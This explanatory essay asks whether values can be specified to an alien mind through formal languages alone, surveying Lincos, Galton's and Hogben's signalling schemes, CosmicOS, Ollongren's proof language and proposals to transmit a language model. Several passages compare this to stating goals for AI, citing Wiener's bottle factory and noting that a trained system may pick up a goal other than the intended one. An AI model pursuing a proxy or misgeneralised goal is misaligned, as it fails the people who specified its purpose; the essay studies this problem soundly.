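# Can values be specified to an alien mind through formal languages alone?

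## What the question asks and the concepts it needs

Since the nineteenth century, scientists and mathematicians have tried to compose messages that a mind with no human language could understand. Most began with arithmetic, assuming that any being able to receive a signal can also count. Their messages mostly convey facts, such as numbers, the chemistry of life or the position of the Earth. Conveying a value is a different task. Suppose a sender wants a distant receiver to protect whatever can suffer. The two share no language, the sender may transmit only symbols and rules for using them, and no reply will come. People who build artificial intelligence (AI) systems face a similar problem, because they also have to state what they want to something that may not think as they do.

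### Symbols, rules and meanings

A sender with some training in logic might write the wish like this:

∀x (Sx → Px)

In the formula ∀x (S(x) → P(x)), ∀x means "for every x" and the arrow means "if ... then". If S stands for "can suffer" and P for "is under the receiver's protection", the formula means that whatever can suffer is under the receiver's protection.

The line belongs to a formal language, which is a set of symbols with exact rules for which strings are well formed and which follow from which. The rules for well-formed strings make up the syntax. Under these rules, the line above is well formed, but the same nine symbols in the order )→xP∀x(Sx are not. The syntax also removes ambiguities found in ordinary speech. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) gives the example "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy", which makes two different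 claims depending on how the listener groups the parts. In a formal language, the writer must use brackets to choose one. The remaining rules govern inference. They allow a person or a machine to derive Pa from the sender's line and Sa without knowing what S, P or a means.

The symbols of a formal language have meaning only under an interpretation, which assigns them objects, properties and relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Model Theory* gives the ordinary sentence "He is killing all of them" as an example. Nobody can call it true or false without knowing who "he" is and what "them" covers. Once we learn that he is Alfonso Arblaster and that they are the pigeons in his loft, the sentence makes a definite claim. The sender's line also depends on its interpretation. If S means "is a prime number greater than two" and P means "is odd", the line becomes a truth of arithmetic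 that has nothing to do with suffering. Logicians call this an unintended model, an interpretation that makes the sentence true but is not the one its author had in mind.

Even with the right interpretation, the receiver still has to know what to do with the line. As a description of the world it is false, since many creatures suffer without the receiver's protection. The sender means it as a specification, a statement of what a system should do or bring about, exact enough to check the system against. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* illustrates the term with a phone app. The users' intention is to stop annoying calls from call centres. The specification requires the app to keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every few days, compare each incoming call with it and refuse the matches. Ordinary English is good enough for this, although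 engineers often translate such a text into a formal language later. An app could meet all these requirements and still let through a call centre that had changed its number yesterday, so a system can satisfy an exact specification and fail the intention behind it.

The computer scientist Raymond Turner distinguishes specifications from descriptions by what should be corrected when a mismatch occurs. A system should be corrected to fit its specification, whereas a description should be corrected to fit the system. Since the two can contain exactly the same information, nothing in ∀x (Sx → Px) marks it as a request rather than a report. The sender would have to convey that as well.

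The receiver in the example is an alien mind, a capable reasoner that may not share our language, body, senses, concepts or motives. The Spectator's *Telegraphing to Mars* (1892) imagined eyeless Martians whose whole civilisation depended on senses that humans lack entirely. Designers of messages have often aimed to be understood by such a receiver. According to *A Firefly-inspired Model for Deciphering the Alien* (2025), a main aim of the field has been a signal that anyone could understand, whatever their language, culture, physiology or psychology.

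In practice, people who design such languages have usually assumed receivers who think somewhat like us. The most developed attempt is Lincos, a language for communicating with extraterrestrials that the Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal published in 1960 and built up from arithmetic. In *Towards a Cosmic Language* (1980), Freudenthal assumed receivers who resemble humans in their mental faculties, though not necessarily in their bodies. *Were it Perfect, Would it Work Better?*, Bassi's 1992 survey of Lincos, explains that the receivers need an intuitive arithmetic similar to ours and a language of their own that handles context, presupposition and implication much as human languages do. Lincos could therefore succeed with such receivers and still fail with a mind that is alien in the full sense.

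### Decoding, reference and adoption

Sending symbols accurately is easier than getting the receiver to act on them as the sender wishes. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) explains that, under Claude Shannon's theorem about noisy channels, some encoding will carry a message essentially free of error, whatever the level of noise. The theorem covers only whether the same symbols arrive. The receiver must then decode the notation, connect the symbols to the intended things and act accordingly.

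Decoding means working out where each symbol begins and ends, which strings are well formed, and which strings follow from others. It can fail even when both sides have the same ideas, because notation is conventional. Scientific American notes that the concept of number may be nearly universal, but numerals are arbitrary. For example, a receiver could understand the number seven and still be unable to interpret the figure 7.

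Reference is the relation between a symbol and the thing in the world it stands for. A receiver could decode the sender's line perfectly, draw every correct inference from it, and still believe that S refers to prime numbers. Grounding is whatever connects symbols to things in the world, and not only to other symbols. The German geometer Moritz Pasch saw the difficulty in 1882. He insisted that the axioms of geometry give only the relations between the concepts "point" and "line", not their meanings. Logicians later proved more general results of this kind.

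Adoption means that the receiver acts on the values in a message, rather than only understanding them. A historian can describe a Roman priest's duties exactly without feeling obliged to perform them. Similarly, a receiver might understand precisely what the sender means by suffering but record it only as an interesting fact about the sender.

Someone who could watch the receiver would want to know which of these had gone wrong, since each calls for a different remedy. But the line in the example is a one-way message, so the receiver cannot ask questions and the sender never learns how it was read.

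### What "alone" rules out

The word "alone" in the question rules out the means by which people without a common language often come to understand each other. The Spectator described those means while criticising Francis Galton, the English polymath, who had proposed in *The Times* that astronomers flash reflected sunlight at Mars. The magazine wrote that if the Martians answered three flashes with three and added numbers correctly, this would establish that they could count. But a traveller among strangers can point to his mouth, mime eating, watch the faces around him and notice which sound accompanies food. Astronomers and Martians would have nothing to point at and could not see each other's bodies, so The Spectator saw no way to get from sums to "any concrete thing".

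A century later, Bassi wrote that Lincos has the same handicap. Children and anthropologists learn a language among people who smile, frown, gesture and correct them, but the receiver of a Lincos message has only the message. The sender therefore needs a self-interpreting message, one meant to teach the language it is written in.

So "alone" excludes pointing at objects, bodies with similar needs and gestures, and feedback in either direction. It also excludes a shared stock of human text, which nobody in 1892 had reason to consider. An AI system trained on very many sentences about pain, cruelty and rescue has already learned how the word "suffer" is used, and English instructions rely on that learning. The Spectator's objection therefore does not directly apply to such a system. If an English instruction succeeds, that is no evidence that a formal language would have been enough.

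One exception is unavoidable because a signal is a physical event. Three pulses can show what "three" means, and a long pulse can show a duration. Freudenthal used both methods, but it is hard to see how a pulse could show suffering.

### Texts to interpret and programs to run

Symbols can also have effects without a reader. A machine that runs a program for adding numbers does not understand that it is adding, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes in its account of the philosopher William Rapaport's views. Knowing the purpose of the code may help a human reader, but the machine can carry out each step without that knowledge. Running a program also does not settle what its symbols stand for. Two addition programs, one using Arabic numerals and the other Roman numerals, compute the same function, but inspecting the code will not always reveal this because someone has to interpret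 the strings as numbers.

The difference matters because AI designers can supply goals in either form. They can write a function that scores outcomes and have a machine search for high scores, or give a language model written instructions that it must interpret. A reader may misunderstand instructions or decline to follow them, but a machine running the simplest kind of program can do neither, because its engineers built it to execute that notation and it has no other aims. Success then depends entirely on reference, meaning whether the quantity in the program is the thing its author cared about.

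Wiener (1960), in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, describes a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. An enormous stock of unsalable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory followed its program correctly by maximising output, but the owner presumably wanted a profit.

Many real systems fall between a text and a program. When designers train a system on a score, the training program runs the score, but the trained system may have picked up some other goal, so we still have to ask whether it adopted the intended one. Interstellar messages can also combine text and program. Physics World's *More questions than answers* (2020), a review of Daniel Oberhaus's book *Extraterrestrial Languages*, lists self-explanatory software and AI chatbots among the more recent proposals. Receivers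 would have to interpret the opening of such a message correctly before they could run the rest.

### From Galton to the messages actually sent

The hope for a language that explains itself is older than the idea of writing to other planets. Shells and Pebbles' *A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part I* traces this hope to seventeenth-century England, where John Wilkins devised words that encoded definitions. His word for a cat, *Zipi*, gives the animal's place in a classification: a beast, of the cat kind, fourth on the list. A reader still needs Wilkins's tables to understand the word. Leibniz wanted a calculus of reasoning instead of a catalogue of the world, and in 1889 the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano suggested that logical symbols could express the propositions of any science if one added symbols for the things it studies. This condition raises the problem of reference, because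 somebody has to explain what the added symbols stand for.

Galton had a method for getting beyond numbers. *Counting on Mars*, an essay by Benjamin Wardhaugh for the British Society for the History of Mathematics, describes an unpublished note in which Galton spelled out sums in flashes and reasoned that beings with "the smallest algebraic knowledge" would work out the signs for plus and equals. Galton's published scheme, *Intelligible signals between neighbouring stars* (1896), went further. As Karl Pearson summarises it in *Life and Letters of Francis Galton*, signals of three lengths lead to numerals, numerals to the value of pi, and pi to the regular polygons. A polygon with 24 sides then supplies a set of directions, like the points of a compass, and with directions and lengths the sender can draw a picture one line segment at a time. Pictures would lead to motion, and motion to verbs.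 This was a substantive reply to The Spectator, which had allowed that pictures might help. The scheme works only if the receiver recognises an arrangement of lines as a likeness of something, and Galton himself required both sides to be equally advanced in science and the arts.

In 1952 the British scientist Lancelot Hogben presented Astraglossa to the British Interplanetary Society. According to CosmicOS's *Astraglossa* (2014), his opening message was an "entrance examination", the sum 1 + 2 + 3 = 6. Further signals marked a statement as correct, denied it or turned it into a question. Hogben planned to move from arithmetic to astronomy, and Time's *Calling All Martians* reported a plan to send the dates of celestial events, as Martians would experience them, as "interplanetary news items". Both sides can see the same sky, so the numbers have something to refer to. Hogben also expected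 replies.

Freudenthal gave up both advantages by writing for receivers "to whom we cannot show things". He thought modern logic had already supplied the syntax and that he only had to build a vocabulary. He took several hundred pages to introduce about two hundred words beyond those of mathematics and logic, including words for right and wrong. A planned second volume never appeared. Lincos is the best-known attempt to reach another mind through a formal language, but it is only partly formal. Bassi points out that Freudenthal deliberately gave it no mechanical rules for telling meaningful expressions from meaningless ones, because he thought full formalisation suited only a language in which nobody had anything to communicate.

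The messages people have sent rely heavily on pictures. In 1974 the Arecibo telescope in Puerto Rico transmitted an image of 1,679 bits towards the star cluster M13 in less than three minutes. *Radio astronomy with the Arecibo 305-m telescope* (2026) describes the transmission as more of a demonstration than an attempt to communicate. M13 is about 22,000 light-years away, so no answer could arrive for some 44,000 years. The next three messages came from a radar at Evpatoria in Crimea: Cosmic Call in 1999, the Teen Age Message in 2001 and a second Cosmic Call in 2003. Aleksandr Zaitsev, who directed them, counted these and Arecibo as the only four completed projects in *Messaging to Extra-Terrestrial Intelligence*. *A Protocol for Messaging to Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (2011) adds A Message From Earth, sent in 2008 towards the planet Gliese 581c. One message that CNRS News describes is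 closer to Hogben. Its twenty pages start with numbers, move on to operators, equality, and true and false, and then include questions for the receiver such as "What is your planet's mass?" These transmissions describe their senders, greet the receiver or ask questions, so they offer almost no evidence about whether a message could convey a value.

Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, gave a well-known statement of the related problem for machines in *Science* in May 1960, the same year as Lincos, though the worry was older. He warned of trouble wherever people couple "two agencies essentially foreign to each other" for a common purpose and communicate that purpose incompletely. If the machine acts too fast for anyone to intervene, he wrote, its users had better be sure that they have given it the purpose they really desire. He drew his examples largely from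 stories about magic that grants wishes literally, such as "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as consolation for the death of his son. Researchers began to study how to state goals exactly as a subject in its own right only decades later, mostly from the 2000s onwards. A post on the forum LessWrong, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, notes how strongly parts of the 1960 article overlap with the forum's discussions of AI risk.

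## Teaching mathematics, logic and programs from nothing

*A Genealogy of Freudenthal's Lincos, Part II* (Shells and Pebbles, 2026) explains that Freudenthal assumed the receivers of Lincos would already know the mathematics and would have to learn the language. Each early lesson therefore uses a new signal to state something familiar. He expected the receivers to work on the messages as codebreakers work on a cipher, but with the advantage that the sender would be trying to help them.

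### The first words

Freudenthal illustrated the difficulty with a lesson that fails. The sender transmits four dots, an arbitrary signal that he writes as POF, two dots, another arbitrary signal written as RIK, and then six dots. A similar line follows:

4 POF 2 RIK 6

2 POF 1 RIK 3

The sender means "4 plus 2 equals 6". But a receiver could take POF to mean "equals" and RIK to mean "subtracted from", which gives "4 equals 2 subtracted from 6" and "2 equals 1 subtracted from 3". More lines of this kind would not show which reading is right, because whenever a plus b equals c, a also equals b subtracted from c.

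Freudenthal repaired the lesson by allowing only one unknown word in each sentence. The sender begins with lines such as 4 RIK 4. RIK can no longer mean "subtracted from", since "4 subtracted from 4" is a number, not a statement. Once the receiver has settled on "equals" for RIK, the line 4 POF 2 RIK 6 leaves only POF to work out.

The choice of examples still matters. In both POF lines above, the first number is twice the second, so POF could also mean "ignore the first number and triple the second". A line such as 3 POF 1 RIK 4 would rule out that meaning. In *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!*, the communications engineer Brian McConnell (2021) teaches addition with a fuller set of eight lines, from "1 ? 1 = 2" to "0 ? 4 = 4", which vary both numbers, reverse their order and include zero.

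The repair also leaves a gap in the meaning of RIK. Every positive number divides itself and is at most itself, so 4 RIK 4 fits "divides" and "is at most" as well as "equals". More equations do not help, because if both sides come to the same positive number, the left side also divides the right side and is at most as large. Only sentences with more structure separate the readings:

| What the sender transmits | RIK as "equals" | RIK as "is at most" | RIK as "divides" |
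|---|---|---|---|
| 4 RIK 4 | true | true | true |
| 4 + 2 RIK 6 | true | true | true |
| if x + a RIK b, then x RIK b − a (for a less than b) | true | true | false |
| if a RIK b, then b RIK a | true | false | false |

Freudenthal uses a formula like the one in the third row when he teaches questions. It rules out "divides", since 2 + 1 divides 6 but 2 does not divide 6 − 1. The formula in the last row would rule out both rivals. But to read either formula, the receiver needs a word for "if ... then", and Freudenthal teaches that word with algebraic formulas that already use words like RIK. Meanwhile, misreading RIK would make other words harder to learn. If the receiver takes RIK to mean "is at most", then 4 POF 2 RIK 6 no longer shows that POF is addition, because 4 minus 2 is also at most 6.

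At the start, then, the receiver has to rely on assumptions about the sender, above all that the examples represent the whole use of the word. Suppose the sender picks five true sentences at random, using the numbers 1 to 10. If RIK means "equals", there are 10 true sentences, all of the form n RIK n. If it means "is at most", there are 55, and the chance that all five have that form is (10/55)⁵, or about 1 in 5,000. If it means "divides", there are 27, and the chance is about 1 in 140. So if all five do have that form, a receiver who trusts the sender to choose without bias has good reason to settle on "equals". But a teacher who starts with the simplest cases might well introduce "is at most" with 1 RIK 1 and 2 RIK 2, and the calculation would then mislead the receiver.

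Freudenthal's 1960 book gives the receiver another clue by teaching "greater than" and "less than" before "equals". A sender who avoids words with overlapping meanings would be unlikely to teach "is at most" right after "less than". More directly, McConnell (2004), in *Algorithmic Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, proposes a primer with false examples as well as true ones. If the receiver learns that 2 RIK 4 is false, it can rule out both "divides" and "is at most" as meanings of RIK. But the receiver must first work out which signal means "false".

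### From binary numerals to questions

After the comparisons, the book moves on to addition and subtraction and then replaces the rows of dots with binary numerals. Freudenthal chose base two because other beings may not have ten fingers. The sender simply equates the two notations, as Bassi shows:

· = 1

·· = 10

··· = 11

···· = 100

Freudenthal deliberately gives no formal definition of number, such as Peano's axioms, and teaches by example throughout. To introduce a variable, the sender transmits 3 + 7 = 7 + 3, then 3 + 11 = 11 + 3, then 3 + 8 = 8 + 3, and finally 3 + A = A + 3. The receiver should conclude that A stands for any number. The last formula would also be true if A meant twelve, but twelve already has a numeral, and later formulas use letters where no single number would fit.

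The sender teaches logical words through algebra. It transmits pairs of formulas in which the second always follows from the first, with the same new word between them, and the receiver should read that word as "implies". The sender teaches "and" and "or" in the same way. Fractions then introduce "and so on", which Freudenthal considered the key to all mathematics. In binary, one third is 0.010101 and never ends, so the signal in place of the missing digits has to mean "and so on". He names a set, such as the prime numbers, only when the receiver already knows some things that belong to it and some that do not. He introduces the general word "set" only after naming several sets.

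A question is a formula with an unknown to find. The sender transmits ?x x + 2 = 7 to ask which x makes the equation true, and then supplies the answer: if x + 2 = 7, then x = 5. In *Communication Against Logical Form* (2008), the writer Vincenzo Latronico points out a difficulty with the question ?x x = 1 + 10. The sender wants the answer x = 11, but x = 1 + 10 is just as true, and the lessons on equality have taught the receiver that 11 and 1 + 10 are interchangeable. A human pupil knows that repeating the question does not answer it. Freudenthal can only show good answers at this stage, because the speakers who can reject a bad one do not appear until the chapter on behaviour.

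Bassi thinks that a receiver who finishes the mathematical chapter is as competent as a first-year logic student and has words for "proposition", "there exists", "true" and "false".

### Signals that display what they mean

Most words in Lincos are arbitrary. A sender could swap the signals for "plus" and "equals" throughout, and the message would work as before. The sender could not swap three pulses and five pulses this way, because a row of three pulses is itself an instance of three. Freudenthal called such signals ideophonetic, meaning that they "both signify and represent their significance". Pauses work similarly. They serve as brackets, with a longer pause marking a stronger division, and he thought any receiver would see this without being told.

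In a purely formal language, the shape of a symbol does not matter as long as the rules stay the same. Freudenthal therefore begins outside formal language, by showing samples. Latronico argues that this is why mathematics comes first, whether or not it is universal. A radio signal can show samples only of numbers and time, and without samples, words could be explained only by other words.

Even a sample can mislead. Five pulses take longer to transmit than three, so a receiver might think the first lessons compare durations rather than numbers. The binary numerals count against this reading, since seven pulses would normally last longer than the three digits of 111.

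Freudenthal dealt with a similar problem when he introduced time. The sender transmits a new word, Dur, followed by a long dash, the word for "equals", another new word, Sec, and a number. The sender then repeats this pattern with dashes of other lengths and their corresponding numbers. Suppose the receiver's clock measures three dashes at 6, 10 and 14 ticks, and the accompanying numbers are 3, 5 and 7. Each dash lasts twice as many ticks as its number, so one Sec must be two ticks long.

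However, a longer dash also contains more wave crests, and Sec might count those. In a passage that Shells and Pebbles quotes, Freudenthal has the sender repeat the lesson on different wavelengths until the receiver notices that the numbers follow the durations regardless of wavelength. This rules out crests, since a dash of the same duration contains more of them at a shorter wavelength. Sec could still mean energy, which also grows with duration if the power is constant, so a careful sender would vary the power too. Latronico mentions the further objection that the relative motion of two planets distorts time signals on the way. At a constant speed, the distortion stretches or shrinks every duration by the same factor, so the proportions stay the same, although the receiver's idea of a second will be slightly wrong.

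Next, the sender starts a clock that ticks on its own wavelength for the rest of the message and gives every moment a date. To teach a word for "happen", the sender makes a noise between two moments, t1 and t2, and then transmits "t1 Usq t2 Fit" followed by a copy of the noise. This means the noise happened from t1 to t2. The sender can now refer to past events, but the only events both sides have witnessed are parts of the message itself.

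### What the receiver has to supply

These lessons depend heavily on Freudenthal's requirement that the receivers think like humans, as Latronico shows with an example. Someone who has seen "=" used only with the numbers 1 to 5 would not be justified in using it with 6 if they followed strict rules alone. People extend it to 6 because they ask what the sender was trying to convey. The receiver must therefore treat the signals as deliberate and look for the intention behind them, although the mathematics contains no instruction to do so.

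Shells and Pebbles connects these lessons with L. E. J. Brouwer, the Dutch mathematician who mentored Freudenthal. Brouwer held that numbers arise when a mind arranges its sensations in sequences and treats some of those sequences as the same. Freudenthal's receiver has to do this with pulses. The connection is an inference, since the 1960 book never mentions Brouwer. It is also odd, because Brouwer thought a speaker could at best prompt a similar construction in another mind, with no guarantee that it would match.

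The computer scientists Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan were more critical. In *Towards Universal Semantic Communication* (2007), they describe "humanlike" as a catch-all for the assumptions the scheme depends on. They argue that nobody can prove Freudenthal's method works, because he never defined his setting precisely. He does not say how many examples make a concept obvious, and he assumes that the concept the receiver notices is the one the new symbol stands for.

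A count shows why it is hard to settle how many examples are needed. The numbers 1 to 10 form 100 ordered pairs, and a relation may hold or fail for each pair, so there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible relations. If the sender transmits all ten lines from 1 RIK 1 to 10 RIK 10, more than a billion billion billion relations (2⁹⁰) still fit. A receiver who considers only "equals", "divides" and "is at most" could decide after one well-chosen sentence, but one who takes every relation equally seriously would need to be told about each of the remaining 90 pairs, and would still know nothing about 11. The number of examples needed therefore depends on which concepts the receiver finds natural, and Freudenthal's only guide to that is the word "humanlike".

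The link between symbol and concept can fail even if the receiver spots the right pattern. Every line of the form n RIK n is symmetrical, so a receiver might notice that the two sides are always equal and still take RIK for a punctuation mark showing the middle of the figure. The line 4 + 2 = 6 would contradict that guess. But with every new word, the receiver has to decide whether a regularity is what the sender is talking about or just a feature of how the sender writes.

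Juba and Sudan wrote that a rigorous analysis of Lincos seemed beyond them, and studied exchanges in which both sides can reply instead. Freudenthal may not have wanted such an analysis. Lentink (2025) argues in *The Cosmic Language* that Freudenthal had goals in mathematics education and formal linguistics as well as in communication with extraterrestrials.

Another problem, according to Bassi, is that Lincos becomes less formal as it covers more subjects. A reader can follow most of the mathematical chapter line by line, with little context. In the chapter on behaviour, speakers abbreviate and leave things out, so a line makes sense only within its conversation. The grammar also becomes less regular. The question mark appears only where there is an unknown to find, so questions with the words for "why" and "whether" look exactly like statements.

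The rules of Lincos start to loosen within the mathematics. Latronico points to the word for "the", which lets a sender write "the x that is greater than 10 and less than 1". The phrase is grammatical but refers to nothing, and since Lincos has no mechanical test for meaningless expressions, the receiver has to think about the numbers to find this out. The loosening is discouraging for anyone who hopes to convey values by formal means alone, because Lincos relies most on rules for numbers and most on the reader's good sense for conduct.

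### Messages to execute

A message made of programs lets the receiver test guesses without asking the sender. CosmicOS, which the programmer Paul Fitzpatrick developed from Freudenthal's ideas, is a message of 272,615 symbols. It uses only 0, 1, an opening bracket and a closing bracket. The message opens with runs of 1s that count up from one and then go through the first primes and squares. Arithmetic and logic come next, followed by simulated logic circuits, a minimal interpreter for compiled Java programs, and a small game that runs on the interpreter. *Message From Space*, a fictional alien transmission, similarly progresses from numbers and equality to an interactive program.

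Every sentence in CosmicOS is an expression that a machine can evaluate, and each should come out true. In Fitzpatrick's readable notation, one such sentence is:

= 42 (+ 20 22)

To evaluate = 42 (+ 20 22), the machine first adds 20 and 22, then compares the result with 42 and returns "true". The transmitted version uses numbers in place of the signs "=" and "+". CosmicOS (2014) explains that the first number in a list is an address in memory, and the function stored there acts on the numbers that follow. At that time equality was at address 2 and addition at address 10, so the sentence became 2 42 (10 20 22). One early line of the message, 2 2 2, means that two equals two. Lines of this kind have the form n RIK n, and they would also be true on a machine with "is at most" at address 2.

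Later concepts usually come with a definition as well as examples. In a sample on the CosmicOS source page, Fitzpatrick defines "square" as a function that multiplies its input by itself, and then adds the test that the square of 10 is 100. The names do not matter, and he notes that the code would work just as well with 9999 in place of "square" and 88 in place of its variable.

A receiver can check whether its guesses about the rules fit together by building a trial machine and running the entire message through it. If a sentence comes out false, some guess is wrong, and the position of the failure is a clue to which one. A working program also lets the receiver explore beyond the examples in a way that a printed list of sums does not. With a circuit simulator, for instance, it can design new circuits and see what they do.

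But these checks cover only the numbers and operations. McConnell estimates that a sender could describe the thousand most significant objects in a solar system with a simulation of less than 100 kilobytes, using about 50 bytes for each object's position and velocity. When the receiver runs it, a thousand points attract one another and move. A receiver who thought this was a mathematical exercise would calculate every position correctly and never learn that the points represented a solar system. McConnell warns that humans might run an alien program and still not understand its purpose.

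Before the receiver can run a program, it must find where each sentence begins and ends, learn to evaluate inner brackets first, and realise that the first number in a list is an instruction. It must then build a machine to run the program. In McConnell's scheme, the primer teaches arithmetic and comparison, along with commands for jumping to another instruction if a condition holds and for storing or recalling data. The jump and storage commands turn a mathematical language into a general programming language. From the primer, the receiver draws up a table of codes, such as 12 for "add" and 16 for "store", and writes software that carries them out. The sender could also describe a network of simple logic gates for the receiver to build or simulate.

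Programs can help only with what comes after the primer, for example by decompressing pictures. The primer has to be uncompressed, because compressed data look random to anyone without the program that unpacks them.

Readers of McConnell's 2021 essay disagreed about whether this could work. One, a scientific programmer for over thirteen years, recalled struggling with code his or her colleagues had recently written, and doubted that anyone could cope with alien software. Another replied that analysts often work out what malicious software does without its source code, even when its makers have tried to stop them. But those analysts usually know which processor the software was written for, which is a large advantage.

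### Ollongren's language for proofs

Alexander Ollongren, a computer scientist at Leiden University, applied machine checking to logic itself. His language shares its name and purpose with Freudenthal's Lincos, but little else. In *Large-Size Message Construction for ETI*, Ollongren and Vakoch (2004) present it as a way to annotate long texts sent in a human language. The annotations would set out the texts' logical content. The system draws on type theory as implemented in Coq, a French proof assistant that checks every step of a formal proof.

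Type theory treats a statement as a type and a proof of the statement as a member of that type. The expression a : A means that a is a proof of A, and A → B is the type of methods that turn a proof of A into a proof of B. Ollongren and Vakoch use this to show that A follows from "A and B", which they write as A ∧ B:

1. Assume x : A ∧ B, so that x is a proof of "A and B".
2. Adopt a general rule for "and". If a method produces a proof of P from a proof of X and a proof of Y, the rule allows it to produce a proof of P from a proof of X ∧ Y.
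3. Put A for X, B for Y, and A for P. The rule now requires a method that takes a proof of A and a proof of B and produces a proof of A.
4. Supply the method that takes both proofs and returns the first.
5. Apply the rule to this method and to x. The result is a proof of A.

If the method returns the second proof instead, the result is a proof of B. Ollongren and Vakoch call this self-interpretation, because the construction that verifies the rule also serves as its meaning, without help from a human language. But this kind of meaning stays within the logic. They take their examples from elementary logic because, they acknowledge, humans and extraterrestrials have no obvious examples in common. A later paper, *On the Concrete Signature of LINCOS*, calls the representations of real things in such texts ad hoc.

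A proof assistant also cannot check whether the starting assumptions are right. Ollongren and Vakoch add several rules as hypotheses, which the system accepts without proof. As printed, one of these, their rule for forming an "and" statement, asserts X ∧ Y for all statements X and Y. It should require proofs of both X and Y, just as their rule for "or" requires a proof of one side. Without this condition, every statement becomes provable. For example, the rule yields a proof of "0 = 1 and B", from which the steps above extract a proof that 0 = 1.

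This is presumably a slip, and it is easy to correct. But a proof assistant would accept the faulty hypothesis, because it only checks what follows from it. A human logician would recognize the intended rule at once, but the receiver of a one-way message might not, because they would be relying on the rule to learn what "and" means.

### Sending a trained model

The most ambitious proposals are to send programs that answer questions. McConnell suggested in 2004 that such programs could act as proxies for the sender, so that the receiver would get replies immediately instead of after years. In Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Will Let Humanity Talk to Alien Civilizations*, Franck Marchis of the SETI Institute and Ignacio López-Francos, an engineer at NASA's Ames Research Center, later proposed transmitting a large language model.

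One of their examples is Llama-3-70B, a model of about 130 gigabytes. They expect current technology to send about 100 bits per second between stars, so transmitting the model would take more than 300 years. A model of a few gigabytes would take less than twenty years. They suggest reaching that size by storing the model's numbers less precisely, but Llama-3-70B has about seventy billion numbers, so a few gigabytes would leave less than one bit for each. A sender would realistically have to choose a much smaller model.

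The mathematics would be the easy part, because running a language model mostly takes multiplication, addition and a few other functions that a primer like the one in CosmicOS could define. The writer Michael Chorost notes in *The Visitor from Planet X* (2024) that a sender would still have to assume that the aliens have computers, recognise the message as a program and can translate it into code for their own machines.

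Even a receiver that managed all this would only have a machine that takes in text and produces text. Marchis and López-Francos write that aliens "could learn one of our languages" and then question the model, but learning the language is the original problem. The model would make it easier, because a receiver could try a sentence and see what came back, which no reader of Lincos can do. But the model would also contain what it had learned from human writing, so the sender would no longer be relying on a formal language alone. And every reply would still be more symbols. The receiver could discover that "suffer" often occurs near "pain" and "help", but it is not clear how it would find out that any of these words had to do with living creatures.

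## Whether another mind would share our mathematics

At a 1971 conference on communicating with extraterrestrials, the historian William McNeill doubted that humans could understand an alien signal. The biologist Francis Crick replied that McNeill was overlooking mathematics, "a natural language" that both sides would probably share. McNeill was unconvinced, but most of the conference agreed with Crick, according to the philosopher Jennifer Whyte in *Mathematical SETIbacks*. Lincos also relies on Crick's assumption that receivers would already know the mathematics.

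Crick's reply runs together three claims:

- Other minds have mathematics equivalent to ours.
- They would recognise our mathematics when it arrived in our notation.
- They would treat it as a medium for talking about something else.

Some of these three claims can be true while others are false. A receiver who counts well might mistake a list of primes for noise, or might recognise the primes and never suspect that the sender had anything else to say. A sender who wants to convey a value needs all three to be true.

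### Why counting may be unavoidable

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave the most developed argument that other minds would have mathematics equivalent to ours. *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (Minsky, 1985) gives two reasons why aliens would think like us. The first, which he calls "economics", is that every mind has limited space, time and materials, and needs symbols for objects, causes and goals to manage them. The second, "sparseness", is that some ideas are so much simpler than any alternative that every evolving intelligence will come across them.

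Minsky's evidence for sparseness came from Turing machines. A Turing machine is a minimal model of a computer. It moves along a tape one square at a time, following a fixed list of rules about what to write and where to go next. Minsky and his student Daniel Bobrow set out to explore all possible machines, beginning with the shortest lists of rules, but they did not get far because the number of machines grows exponentially. In one common format with two symbols, there are 64 machines with a single internal state, 20,736 with two states and nearly 17 million with three.

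Among the first few thousand machines, some stopped, many erased their input, and most got stuck repeating the same steps. The few that did anything interesting all did the same thing, which was to lengthen a string of symbols by one, over and over. Two rules are enough for this:

1. If the square is blank, write 1 and move right.
2. If the square already holds a 1, leave it and move right.

A machine that extends a string from 1 to 11 to 111 is in effect counting. Minsky inferred that a machine that counted in a similar but not identical way would have to be far more complicated, so a brain would be unlikely to think of one before it had found ordinary counting many times.

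He supported this by trying to change arithmetic slightly. As a schoolboy he spent days looking for numbers with three signs instead of plus and minus, and never found any that worked. If 4 is removed from the number system, 2 + 2 needs another answer. If that answer is 5, then 5 becomes an even number, and so do 7 and 9. Once all the other numbers are adjusted to fit, only their names have changed. He concluded that anything resembling arithmetic is either identical to it or "unthinkably complicated and arbitrary".

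Taken literally, this claim is too strong. A creature could count "none, one, two, many" and still add and multiply, since 1 + 1 is two, 2 + 1 is many, and the order of the numbers doesn't matter. This system is simpler than ours and might be all that an animal with two young needs. Subtraction fails, though, because many minus one could be two or many. Minsky considers a related case in which 139 and 145 are the same number, so that 6 equals 0 and 4 + 5 equals 3. He dismisses such systems as useless for keeping track of real things. But that argument singles out our arithmetic partly by its usefulness, and what is useful depends on how a creature lives. The claim is safer for minds that need an endless supply of different numbers.

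The search also found only a way to add one. A mind would still have to build addition, multiplication and primes on top of that, and the experiment does not show that every mind would do so. Minsky called his own arguments "very weak" and thought they might hold only for beings at a fairly early stage, still concerned with survival and controlling their surroundings.

Even so, sparseness helps answer an objection by the philosopher André Kukla, which the blog post *Could we communicate with extraterrestrials?* (2016) describes. Kukla grants that the laws of nature are the same everywhere. But no civilisation knows all the truths about nature, and two civilisations might know entirely different ones. He thinks we have no basis for saying how likely this is. If each side knew a thousand truths picked at random from a million, they would have one in common on average. But nobody discovers truths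 at random, and if every civilisation starts with the simplest, the overlap could be large. Kukla extends his objection to mathematics, but the blogger finds this hard to believe. People have learned to work with a huge variety of formal systems, including inconsistent ones, so it would be surprising if we could make no sense of an alien one.

### What a radio telescope implies

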